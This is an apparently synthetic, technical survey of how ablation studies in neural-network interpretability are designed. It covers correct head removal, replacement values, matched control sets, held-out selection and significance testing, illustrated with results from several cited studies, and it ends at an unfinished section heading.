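# Controls and Readouts in Ablation Studies of Neural Network Components

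## What an ablation study measures

An ablation study disables one part of a neural network and records how the output changes. The network is already trained, and its weights don't change. The intervention lasts for one forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. If the network does worse at a task with the part disabled, researchers usually take this as evidence that the part helps with that task. Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained networks do from their internal computations. Engineers also use ablation scores to decide which parts of a network they can prune.

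A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can disable on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a single direction in the activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI on which much of this research still runs, the vector has 768 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers. No layer overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

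final vector = token's starting vector + sum of all attention-head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then uses these weights to average vectors computed at those positions. The result is a vector r_h, which has 64 entries in GPT-2 small. An output matrix W_O^h maps r_h to a vector with 768 entries, W_O^h r_h, which is added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

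The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in a layer processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP adds these vectors up, each scaled by its neuron's activation. After the last layer, the network normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities for the next token.

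### Removing the component that the study names

Because heads add their outputs together, an experimenter can delete one of them exactly. Where in the code the deletion happens matters a great deal, though. For speed, standard software does not multiply each r_h by its own matrix. It stacks the twelve result vectors of a layer into one vector of 768 entries and multiplies that by one large matrix W_O, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two procedures are equivalent, since W_O is just the twelve smaller matrices side by side:

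W_O [r_1; r_2; …; r_12] = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2 + … + W_O^12 r_12

Setting r_h to zero before the multiplication removes one term of this sum and leaves the other eleven unchanged. After the multiplication, every entry is a sum over all twelve heads, so no entry can be deleted as belonging to one head. The first 64 entries are easy to mistake for the first head's output because the product also has 768 entries.

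An attention block's output mixes its heads, so zeroing one entry of that output does not remove one head. Suppose two heads produce the single numbers r_1 and r_2, and the rows of W_O are (1, 2) and (3, 4). The block then returns (r_1 + 2r_2, 3r_1 + 4r_2). Removing head 1 should leave (2r_2, 4r_2), but zeroing the first entry of the output leaves (0, 3r_1 + 4r_2), which keeps head 1's larger term, 3r_1, and loses head 2's 2r_2.

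Huang (2026) found this mistake while auditing an existing implementation and, in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured its effect on results in GPT-2 small. In the copying task, the model received four English words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang recorded how far the log-probability of that word fell, once with the head's slice zeroed before the output projection and once with the same-numbered slice zeroed after it. The two sets of per-head effects were almost uncorrelated (Pearson r = 0.057, Spearman 0.110), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Two random lists of five heads would also have no overlap about five times in six, so the misplaced intervention did no better than chance at finding the heads that the correct one found. In DistilGPT2,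 a smaller relative, r was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. Results from two models in one family don't establish how large the discrepancy is in other networks, but the algebra holds wherever an output projection mixes heads.

It also suggests why the correlation is so low. In GPT-2 small, the misplaced intervention removes 64 of the 768 entries from every head's contribution. If the named head's output is spread evenly over the entries, eleven twelfths of its squared length remains. A more fundamental problem is that the result depends on the choice of basis. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so, leaving normalisation aside, rotating every matrix that connects to it would not change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would change the effect of the misplaced ablation but not that of the correct one, so the misplaced ablation does not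 measure a property of the head.

The remedy is to intervene on each head's output before the projection, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) do. In the second study's models, several heads share one set of keys and values, the inputs to the weighted average, so intervening on the shared part would disturb all of those heads at once. The same study ablates at every position in the text, because a head silenced only at the last position can still act through the earlier ones. Huang's code includes automatic tests to check that the intervention zeroes the requested slice and leaves every other channel unchanged.

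### What goes in the component's place

An experimenter who removes a component's output has to replace it with something, because the rest of the network still needs an input there and, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes, a transformer has no null value for a component. Four replacements matter here, with A(x) denoting the component's output on input x.

| Replacement | Value written in | What goes and what stays |
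|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Both the part that varies with the input and the constant part go |
| Mean | The average of A over a reference set of inputs | The varying part goes, the constant part stays |
| Resample | A(x′) for another input x′, drawn at random | The information about x goes, information about x′ comes in |
| Optimal | The constant a* that leaves the ablated model with the lowest expected loss | The varying part goes, and a constant fitted to do the least harm comes in |

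Zero ablation is the easiest kind to implement but the hardest to justify, because nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a head or a neuron. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an exception for networks trained with whole layers dropped out, since their training included such zeros. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is common to the reference inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, because a reference set of similar sentences lets the experimenter isolate one narrow task while general grammar processing continues. The reference set therefore partly defines what an experiment removed. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations, and in a nonlinear network the results can differ widely.

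*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts wrong information, either by making later layers respond as if to a different input or by conflicting with the other components and producing a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion indicates what the component contributes. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and is always certain of its answer. If the information is deleted, the classifier should assign probability ½ to each label, for a loss of log 2. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

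Their proposal is to write in the constant that hurts least,

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the intact model's output, M_A(X, a) its output with component A set to a, and L the loss between the two. No replacement that is independent of the input can score a lower expected loss. A random replacement is an average over constants, and an average cannot lie below its smallest member. Any damage beyond the optimum must then be spoofing, since the optimal constant gives away no information about the input either.

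Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and require the model to supply the name of the one who receives something. Across all heads and MLP layers, the average increase in loss was 0.0584 under zero ablation, 0.0559 under resampling, 0.0405 under mean ablation and 0.0035 under optimal ablation. For the median component, the increase under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of that under zero ablation and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of the increase measured by the other three methods therefore came from the inserted value. One drawback of optimal ablation is that a* must be fitted by gradient descent for each component and task. Another, which Li and Janson concede, is that the fitted constant could activate a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task.

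Zeroing a component can badly damage a model even when the component carries almost no information about the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four entries in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B that reach thousands of times the typical size and hardly change from one input to the next. When they set those entries to zero, perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they set the entries to their mean instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94 per cent. The entries matter because later layers depend on them as a fixed offset, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zero ablation that they process the text. The effect of zeroing varies between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined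 Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models and found that zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to above 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B.

Interventions that use real activations can also produce unrealistic states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.4r from its centre. Some such departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate normally inactive pathways, and the experimenter may then attribute those pathways' effects to the component.

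The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes very little difference in practice. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads selected for school-level maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, and the score dropped by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers an explanation for such similar results. In five of the seven models it tested, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. The mean activations in those models were close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same vector. In GPT-2, whose means often lie well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

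The type of question also matters, because a claim that a component is necessary may be fairly robust to the choice of replacement when a claim that it is sufficient is not. *Through the Looking Glass* identified the components behind individual predictions and replaced them. Its measure of their necessity was 81 per cent with zero replacement, 74 per cent with mean replacement and 75 per cent with resample replacement. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33, 5 and 3 per cent of cases, respectively.

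### The effect and the contrast

Let S be the selected set, the components that a researcher singled out by some score and now wants to test. Let m be the readout, the quantity in which the researcher measures the change, with the sign arranged so that higher is better. The effect of ablating S on input i is

e_i(S, m) = m_i(intact) − m_i(S ablated).

A positive effect means that the ablation did harm. To learn whether the harm has anything to do with the choice of S, the researcher ablates K control sets C_1, …, C_K in the same way and subtracts their average effect:

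contrast_i(S, m) = e_i(S, m) − (1/K) Σ_k e_i(C_k, m).

The mean of this contrast over N inputs is the number that studies tend to report.

Each of the three steps requires a separate decision. The control sets appear only in the subtracted term, so changing them can shrink, enlarge or reverse the contrast without changing the effect of S. The readout m appears in both terms. If an ablation lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is 0 when m is accuracy, because the answer is still the most likely one, and about 0.41 when m is log-probability. The last step is averaging over inputs, where a mean near zero can mean either that the ablation had no effect on any input or that gains and losses cancelled. Ablation also requires choosing a replacement value, which must be the same for S and the controls. Otherwise, the contrast will partly reflect the difference between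 the two replacements.

### Why a raw drop is weak evidence

Ablating almost any part of a network may lower performance, so a drop alone doesn't show that the ablated component has a specific role. Many studies nevertheless rely on that drop alone. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon and replaced their activations with a mean value. Performance fell by 7.88 per cent on average, compared with 5.82 per cent when random units were ablated instead. The difference is about 2 points, so ablating random units produced roughly three quarters of the raw drop.

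Removing an unrelated set of heads can even do far more damage than removing the selected set. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed a few heads that they had linked to reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of about one problem. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the same model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3. Removing random heads is not always so harmful. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, knocking out five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by about 6 points on the maths problems, with a spread nearly as large, and by under 3 points on the other tasks. Since the background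 level of harm varies this much between models and tasks, researchers can't assume a value for it.

Some of the damage from an ablation depends on where the disturbance enters the network. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) treated mean ablation as a push to the residual stream. They compared it with a push of the same length at the same place, but with its entries shuffled to remove any relation to what the block had computed. On 50,000 images, the two did almost equal damage to MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer. The average difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, against a mean drop of 0.34 points per block. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation was worse than the shuffled one by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect when a block's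 content matters. Ablating a single MambaVision block does too little damage for a large difference to be possible, and Kousar and Zia report that content accounts for about as large a share of the accuracy loss there as in Swin-T, another attention-only model. Even so, a researcher with only the raw drops could not tell a block whose computation the classifier needs from one that happens to sit at a sensitive spot.

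## How control components are chosen and tested

The interpretation of a contrast depends on how the control sets differ from the selected set. If the selected heads are all in the first two layers and the control heads come from all twelve, a large contrast might be due to the heads' layers rather than the particular heads selected. Researchers therefore choose controls that share some property with the selected set. Each shared property rules out one alternative explanation of the damage but leaves others open.

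| Control | How the researcher obtains it | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Draw the same number of components from the whole network | Losing any components of that number does this much harm | The selected components sit in sensitive layers |
| Layer-matched | From each layer, draw as many unselected components as the selected set has there | The harm comes from the layers | The selected components are more active than their neighbours |
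| Activity-matched | Replace each selected component with one of similar average activation | Any strongly active components would matter this much | The selected components write longer vectors to the residual stream |
| Norm-matched | Add components in random order until their joint output is as long as the selected set's | Removing that much signal does the harm | A few strong contributions matter more than many weak ones |
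| Displacement-matched | Move other components as far from their usual values as the selected ones | A shift of that size does harm anywhere | The same shift changes the residual stream by different amounts |
| Lowest-scoring | Take the components at the bottom of the ranking | The ranking is unrelated to the effect of ablation | The bottom components work against the behaviour |
| Off-target task | Ablate the selected set again on a different task | The components matter for everything | The other task is harder to disrupt |

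### Random and layer-matched sets

Uniform random sets are the easiest to draw. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used them in a test of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, to check whether particular neurons handle particular constructs of the Python language. For the for loop, Wilam took the 5 per cent of MLP neurons that responded most to the word "for" when it opened a loop, compared with the same word in a comment, a string or a name. This gave 7,373 neurons per construct. Zeroing them raised the model's loss at positions where the construct's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of pretraining, the median rise over 16 constructs was 0.40 nats more than the average for 200 random sets of the same size. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and 0.40 nats of extra loss means that the probability of the correct token falls by a third.)

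So removing these neurons does more harm than removing 7,373 random ones would. But Wilam also found that the for loop's neurons are concentrated among those that the same procedure picked for many other constructs. A random set contains fewer of these shared neurons, so the extra harm could come from removing neurons that help with Python code in general, rather than for loops in particular.

Layer matching is most useful when the selection score favours some layers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 heads, looking for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of the model's written reasoning. It scored heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest. High-scoring heads are more common in late layers, so control heads drawn uniformly from the whole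 model would have come from earlier layers, on average, than the selected heads. The control ablation therefore removed the same number of heads from each layer as the main ablation, drawn at random from the heads that had not been selected. Removing 256 selected heads lowered accuracy on 32 maths problems from 64.1 to 48.8 per cent, and removing 256 control heads lowered it to 52.7 per cent. The drops were thus 15 and 11 points, and the 4-point difference is small beside the 95 per cent intervals, which extend almost 10 points either way.

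Drawing a layer-matched control set takes some care when several of the selected components are in the same layer. Huang selected five heads for the copying task in GPT-2 small, three in layer 0 and one each in layers 1 and 11. Huang draws all of a layer's substitutes together, without repeats, from the heads that were not selected. Replacing each head independently could use the same substitute for all three heads in layer 0, or include a selected head in the control set. Huang's method allows 84 choices of three heads in layer 0 and 11 choices in each of the other two layers, or 10,164 possible control sets.

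### Matching activity, output size and displacement

Neurons in the same layer can differ greatly in how strongly they respond, and zeroing a strongly active neuron changes the layer's output more. Wilam shows how this can inflate the contrast between selected and random neurons. The score behind the 0.40-nat result expresses each neuron's response in units of its usual spread at similar positions in a prompt. When Wilam pooled all positions and used one spread per neuron, the newly selected neurons did 0.73 nats more damage than random sets, though the pooled score was not a better guide to what the neurons do. Wilam attributes the increase to neurons whose activations are large only because of where in the prompt they are measured, since ablating larger activations does more damage.

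Activity matching keeps differences in average activation from skewing the comparison between selected and control neurons. The researcher records each neuron's average activation on the task's inputs, sorts the neurons into bands, and picks an unselected neuron from the same band as a control for each selected one. Matched neurons can still add different amounts to the residual stream because their output vectors differ in length.

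When the components are features of a sparse autoencoder, the controls have to be matched to them at least partly on activity. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Most features are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Removing features drawn at random from the whole dictionary would therefore have almost no effect, and nearly any selected set would look important by comparison.

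Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, drew controls from the active features and then matched them on norm, the length of a vector. Their selected set S consists of features that are active both when a model answers a question directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning. If a_i is the activation of feature i and d_i its direction, ablating S from the direct answer removes

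v_S = Σ_{i in S} a_i d_i.

For the control set C, Wang and colleagues add other active features in random order until

| ‖v_C‖ − ‖v_S‖ | ≤ τ ‖v_S‖,

where τ is a small tolerance. Ablating the shared features lowered the probability of the answer by between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the model and dataset. The norm-matched controls lowered it by 0.017 to 0.173, which the paper describes as close to zero. That is a generous description of the upper end. The figure of 0.173 comes from Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school science questions, where removing the most active features, equal in number to the shared ones, lowered the probability by only 0.366.

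Some of the control effect may not come from removing the control features. In a check on their code, Wang and colleagues ablated features that are active only after written reasoning. These features have zero activation in the direct answer, so according to the paper's formula the intervention subtracts nothing, yet the average drop in probability ranged from 0.008 to 0.096. If the same background drop is present in the other conditions, a control effect of a few hundredths is weak evidence about the features that were removed.

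A control set matched on total length can still differ in composition, because many weak features can add up to the same length as a few strong ones. Wang and colleagues found that removing the most active features did about as much damage as removing an equal number of shared features, or slightly more. Their norm-matched control therefore rules out the amount of signal removed as the explanation, but the shared features may still matter because they are individually strong. Kousar and Zia match on norm without using other components. They use shuffled vectors, which keep the length and position of a block's displacement.

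A displacement-matched control is useful when the selection score and the replacement value depend on the same property. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons whose activations on one language are well separated from their activations on others, then ablates them by substituting their mean activation over the other languages. By construction, this replacement moves the selected neurons furthest, so the size of the change might itself cause the damage. As a control, the study uses random neurons from outside the selected pools, the same number in every layer. Each is paired with a selected neuron and moved by the same number of its own standard deviations, between 1.6 and 2.2.

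In Llama-3.1-8B, the controls raised the loss on the target language by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. In SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 0.010 and 1.395. These averages are rough because they come from only three random draws, but how far the neurons were moved is unlikely to explain a roughly hundredfold difference. The matching also somewhat favours a larger effect from the controls, because a random neuron moved by two standard deviations may end up at a value it rarely takes, while the selected neurons' new values are typical of text in other languages. The downstream changes may still differ in size, since one standard deviation of one neuron can alter the residual stream far more than one standard deviation of another.

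### The lowest-scoring components

Using the lowest-ranked components as the control can mislead, as Khan, P and Shaik (2026) show in *Deneb-Vritra*. They studied a fine-tuned version of Laya, a model that takes a text, a question and several answer options and gives each option a score. Every option has a short name and a one-sentence description. To learn whether the model relies on the name or the description, they moved each name onto another option's description. They measured the shortcut rate, the share of questions on which the model chose the option with the right name and the wrong description.

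They ablated each of the model's 448 heads in turn and ranked the heads by how much each ablation reduced the misplaced name's lead over the correct description. Heads at the top promote the name. Heads at the bottom have negative scores because removing them increases the name's lead, so removing them should make the shortcut more frequent.

That is what happened on two groups of questions that had played no part in the ranking. The shortcut rate was 75.0 per cent in the intact model. It fell to 66.9 per cent without the ten highest-ranked heads, was 73.6 per cent on average without ten random heads, and rose to 82.5 per cent without the ten lowest-ranked heads. Measured as a reduction in the shortcut rate, the effects are 8.1, 1.4 and −7.5 points:

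- contrast with random heads: 8.1 − 1.4 = 6.7 points
- contrast with the lowest-ranked heads: 8.1 − (−7.5) = 15.6 points

Changing the control more than doubles the contrast, although the effect of the top ten heads is the same in both lines. The smaller contrast is uncertain because, with 160 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the rate without the top ten heads runs from 59.3 to 73.7 per cent, which just includes the average for random heads.

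Heads from the middle of a ranking by ablation effect are also poor controls. They rank there because removing them had little effect, so the control effect to be subtracted is known in advance to be near zero. If the ranking uses a score that does not measure ablation effect, such as kurtosis, it is unclear what removing a low-ranked head will do. A head with low kurtosis spreads its attention over many sentences, and it could be useless or essential to some other part of the computation. Comparing the top and bottom of a ranking fairly tests whether the ranking predicts anything, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the top components matter.

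### The same components on another task

To show that a component serves one task in particular, which none of the controls so far can do, the researcher also ablates the selected set on an off-target task. For Khan and colleagues, a natural choice was the same kind of question with every name matched to its proper description. The intact model answered 90.3 per cent of these questions correctly.

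Removing the 80 highest-ranked heads cut the shortcut rate to 29.4 per cent, whereas removing 80 random heads left it at 66.8 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions also fell to 41.9 per cent with the highest-ranked heads removed, compared with 85.2 per cent with the random heads removed. Part of the fall in the shortcut rate therefore reflects general damage to the model, since a model that answers badly in general will also choose the misleadingly named option less often. Khan and colleagues conclude that the 80 heads do more than read names. Removing only the top ten heads left accuracy on ordinary questions at 87.5 per cent.

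Tasks differ in how easily an ablation disrupts them. A set of heads might do more harm on the target task simply because any set of heads would. The quantity to test is therefore

specificity(S) = effect of S on the target task − effect of S on the off-target task,

and the researcher compares it with the same difference for control sets. This tests for component specificity and task specificity together, since the selected set has to favour the target task by more than other components do.

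### When a matched set does not exist

Matching requires enough unselected components with the right property. In their largest experiment, Bogdan and colleagues ablated 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, including more than half of the heads in some late layers. Those layers had too few unselected heads for a control set of the same size. If the selected heads make up a fraction f of a layer, with f above one half, and the control set is equally large, at least a fraction 2f − 1 of the layer's heads must be in both sets. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a layer in which 60 per cent of heads are selected. That is 24 of 40 heads, which leaves 16 unselected, so a control set of 24 must include at least 8 selected heads.

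For those layers, they replaced the random draw with the heads of lowest kurtosis. Heads that are in both the control and the selected set make the two effects more similar, so the contrast is too small. The rest of the control comes from the bottom of the ranking, which can bias the contrast in either direction. The 512-head contrast is therefore not directly comparable with the 256-head one. Selecting fewer heads would avoid the overlap, but when each set had 128 heads, removing either one did not lower accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

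Researchers can also disable particular connections instead of whole heads, which makes a control possible even if every head in the layer takes part in the behaviour. Khan and colleagues did this in Laya, a model with 28 layers. The model's score for each option is read at that option's marker token. In layers 14 to 17, they blocked attention from every marker to its own option's name in all heads at once, and the shortcut rate on 320 questions fell from 66.9 to 16.2 per cent. The controls blocked attention from the same markers to the question, the text or the other options, and none of these changed the rate by more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers.

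A control can also be matched too closely. Suppose a researcher uses the most active features as an activity-matched control for Wang and colleagues' shared features. Removing either set does about equal damage, so the contrast would be roughly zero, even though removing the shared features sometimes destroys most of the model's confidence in its answer. One reason is that the most active features can include the shared ones. The other, more general reason is that if a feature supports the answer by being strongly active, a search for equally active features will tend to find others that also support it. The same problem arises in statistics when a study adjusts for a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug that works by lowering blood pressure will look useless if patients who take it are compared only with others whose blood pressure is equally low.

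Matching controls to the selected components on layer, component type or the length of a neuron's output vector is less likely to remove part of the function under study, because these properties do not depend on what the component does on the task's inputs. Activity and output norm on those inputs may be part of that function. If ablating the selected components still has a different effect from ablating controls matched on these two properties, the case for the selected components is stronger. If the difference disappears, the researcher cannot tell whether activity was a confounder or the means by which the components work.

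### Selecting on one half of the data and testing on the other

Even a perfectly matched control is unfair if the researcher uses the same data to select the components and to test them. Measured effects contain noise, so the highest scores are partly due to chance. If 144 heads all had the same true effect and equally noisy measurements, the top five would still average about two standard errors above the rest. Control sets don't have this upward bias because the researcher didn't choose them for their results. Testing the selected set on fresh data removes the bias.

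The test that removes this bias has five steps:

1. Split the inputs into a selection half and an evaluation half before measuring any effect.
2. Score the components on the selection half and take the top n as S.
3. Measure the effect T of S on the evaluation half.
4. Draw B control sets by the chosen rule and measure their effects T_1, …, T_B on the evaluation half.
5. Count the k control sets whose effect is at least T, and compute p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

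The null hypothesis is that S is no different from a set drawn by the control rule. If this is true, S is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering of the B + 1 sets, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most one time in twenty. Adding 1 to both counts includes S in the ordering, so the p-value is never zero.

Huang applied this to GPT-2 small with 200 copying examples, 100 in each half, and B = 1,000. On the evaluation half, the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.353 to 0.474. An effect of 0.412 nats lowers the probability of the correct word by about a third.

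| Sets | Average effect (nats) | Middle 90 per cent of draws | Contrast | k | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.383 | 0 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.361 | 0 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 |

The selected heads' position in the network therefore accounts for about an eighth of their effect. However, the two control averages come from different pools. Huang's random sets can include the selected heads, and about one draw in six contains at least one of them. An average of 0.029 nats over 144 heads totals about 4.2 nats. The five selected heads contribute 2.06 of that, so the other 139 average about 0.015. In DistilGPT2, removing the selected heads from the pool lowers the random control's average effect from 0.080 to about 0.042 nats, which is below the layer-matched control's 0.054. The original, higher random average is therefore not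 evidence that the selected heads sit in unusually insensitive layers.

The p-value of 0.001 shows only that some heads reproducibly matter more than others for this task, so the size of the contrast is more informative. To save computation, Huang averaged the effects of removing each head alone instead of ablating five heads together. By that measure, the five heads with the largest individual effects necessarily have a higher average than any other set of five, of which there are about 481 million. The ranking of the heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (Spearman 0.974), so the selected heads stayed near the top and a random draw had hardly any chance of matching them.

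The same test is more demanding when components are selected by a score other than an ablation effect. Wilam chose neurons by how they respond and Bogdan and colleagues chose heads by where they attend, so their controls test whether the score predicts damage. Both studies also removed all the components in a set together, and the joint effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. In Laya, removing the highest-ranked head lowered the shortcut rate on new questions by 4.4 points, while removing the top three lowered it by only 2.5, although a gap that small could be sampling error.

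Evaluation data can also be of a different kind from selection data. Huang's two halves contain the same sort of word lists, whereas Khan and colleagues ranked heads on questions about departments and topics and tested them on questions about hardware failures and sentiment. They also tested ways of reassigning the names that they had not used for the ranking. When they scrambled the names at random, removing the top ten heads lowered the shortcut rate from 42.5 to 30.0 per cent, while removing random heads lowered it to 40.0 per cent. If a ranking holds up on such data, there is better evidence that it reflects a general behaviour and not the details of one set of questions.

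### Huang's test of task specificity

For the off-target task, Huang used simple additions, which GPT-2 small never answers correctly. The model still assigns some probability to the right answer, and an ablation can lower that probability. Removing the selected heads had an effect of 0.412 nats on copying, which was 0.139 nats larger than the effect on arithmetic. It must therefore have reduced performance on arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two thirds as much. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so disturbing them can affect almost all of the model's later computation.

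Random sets had an average difference of 0.011 nats, but the middle 90 per cent of them ranged from −0.130 to 0.163. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference in favour of copying at least as large as that of the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 0.078. Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The selected heads kept their advantage over both kinds of control on the copying task (p = 0.001 for each), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274.

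More control draws would not have settled the question. With B = 1,000, the standard error of a p-value near 0.078 is below 0.01, so the first result was a fairly precise estimate for those examples. The later result used a different sample of inputs. In DistilGPT2, the difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats with p = 0.001, so the same procedure can detect task specificity when it is large. For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports component specificity on the copying task but not task specificity.

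### Long tails and the smallest possible p-value

A test with B random draws cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). The minimum is 0.001 for Huang's 1,000 control sets, and the reported value means only that no control set did as well. The minimum is 0.17 for the five random sets that Khan and colleagues averaged for each comparison. It is 0.25 for the three draws in the displacement study, and that study's argument depends on the size of the difference.

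The limit is stricter when a study runs several tests. Wilam compared the neurons for each of 16 constructs with 320 random sets and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. The smallest possible p-value was 1/321, which becomes 0.0498 when multiplied by 16, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 200 random sets, the corrected value would have been 16/201, or 0.08, and no construct could have passed however large its effect. At the end of pretraining, 8 of the 16 constructs exceeded all 320 random sets, and all 8 remained significant after correction.

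Wilam decided against dividing the contrast by the standard deviation of the control effects, as in an ordinary z-score. This would have avoided the limit, but the distribution of control effects has a long tail, because a few random sets happen to contain neurons on which the model depends heavily, and ablating those sets does far more damage than ablating the rest. The standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it was not a usable unit.

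Suppose that a model can lose either of two neurons without much harm, but that losing both raises its loss by 5 nats. A random 5 per cent of the neurons contains both about once in 400 draws, so a researcher who draws 20 control sets will probably miss this combination. If the other effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, a selected set whose effect is 0.4 nats above the control average appears to be 8 standard deviations away. If one of the damaging sets turns up among 320 draws, the standard deviation rises to about 0.28 nats, and the same selected set is only about 1.4 standard deviations away. Its p-value by counting is 2/321, or about 0.006, which depends on how many control sets did more damage but not on how much more they did.

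Wilam's main claim pools the results across constructs. For 14 of the 16 constructs, the selected neurons did more damage than the average random set (sign test, p = 0.002). The test assumes that a random set has a 50% chance of doing more damage than average. With a long upper tail in the damage, most random sets fall below the average, so chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than 8 successes in 16, and the test probably understates the evidence.

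### Differences and ratios

Some studies divide the effect of interest by a comparison effect instead of subtracting it. Huang's figures of 0.412 and 0.029 nats would give "fourteen times the effect of random heads", which is easy to grasp. But when the denominator is this small, slight changes in it alter the ratio greatly. If the selected heads are left out of the random pool, the control effect falls to about 0.015 and the ratio rises to about 27, while the difference moves only from 0.383 to 0.397 nats. Some of Huang's random sets also had negative effects, for which a ratio has no useful meaning.

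*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* scores its neurons by dividing the damage to the target language by the average damage to other languages. For the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that both its own method and an older one had picked, the score was 203 on Wikipedia text and 461 on a second collection. Damage to the target language was 0.265 nats on Wikipedia and 0.395 nats on the second collection. Damage to other languages, rounded to three decimals, was 0.001 nats on both. The unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.0015, which would put the Wikipedia score between 177 and 530.

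Ratios and differences can rank two sets of neurons in opposite orders. In SmolLM3-3B on Wikipedia text, ablating the neurons that both methods picked raised the loss on the target language by 0.330 nats more than on other languages, and the ratio of on-target to off-target damage was 239. Ablating the neurons that only the new method picked gave a larger difference, 0.704 nats, but a lower ratio, 204. The second set is twice as large, which explains much of its greater effect. Its ratio is lower because its off-target damage was 0.003 nats, compared with 0.001 for the first set.

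## Cases in which the choice of control changed the conclusion

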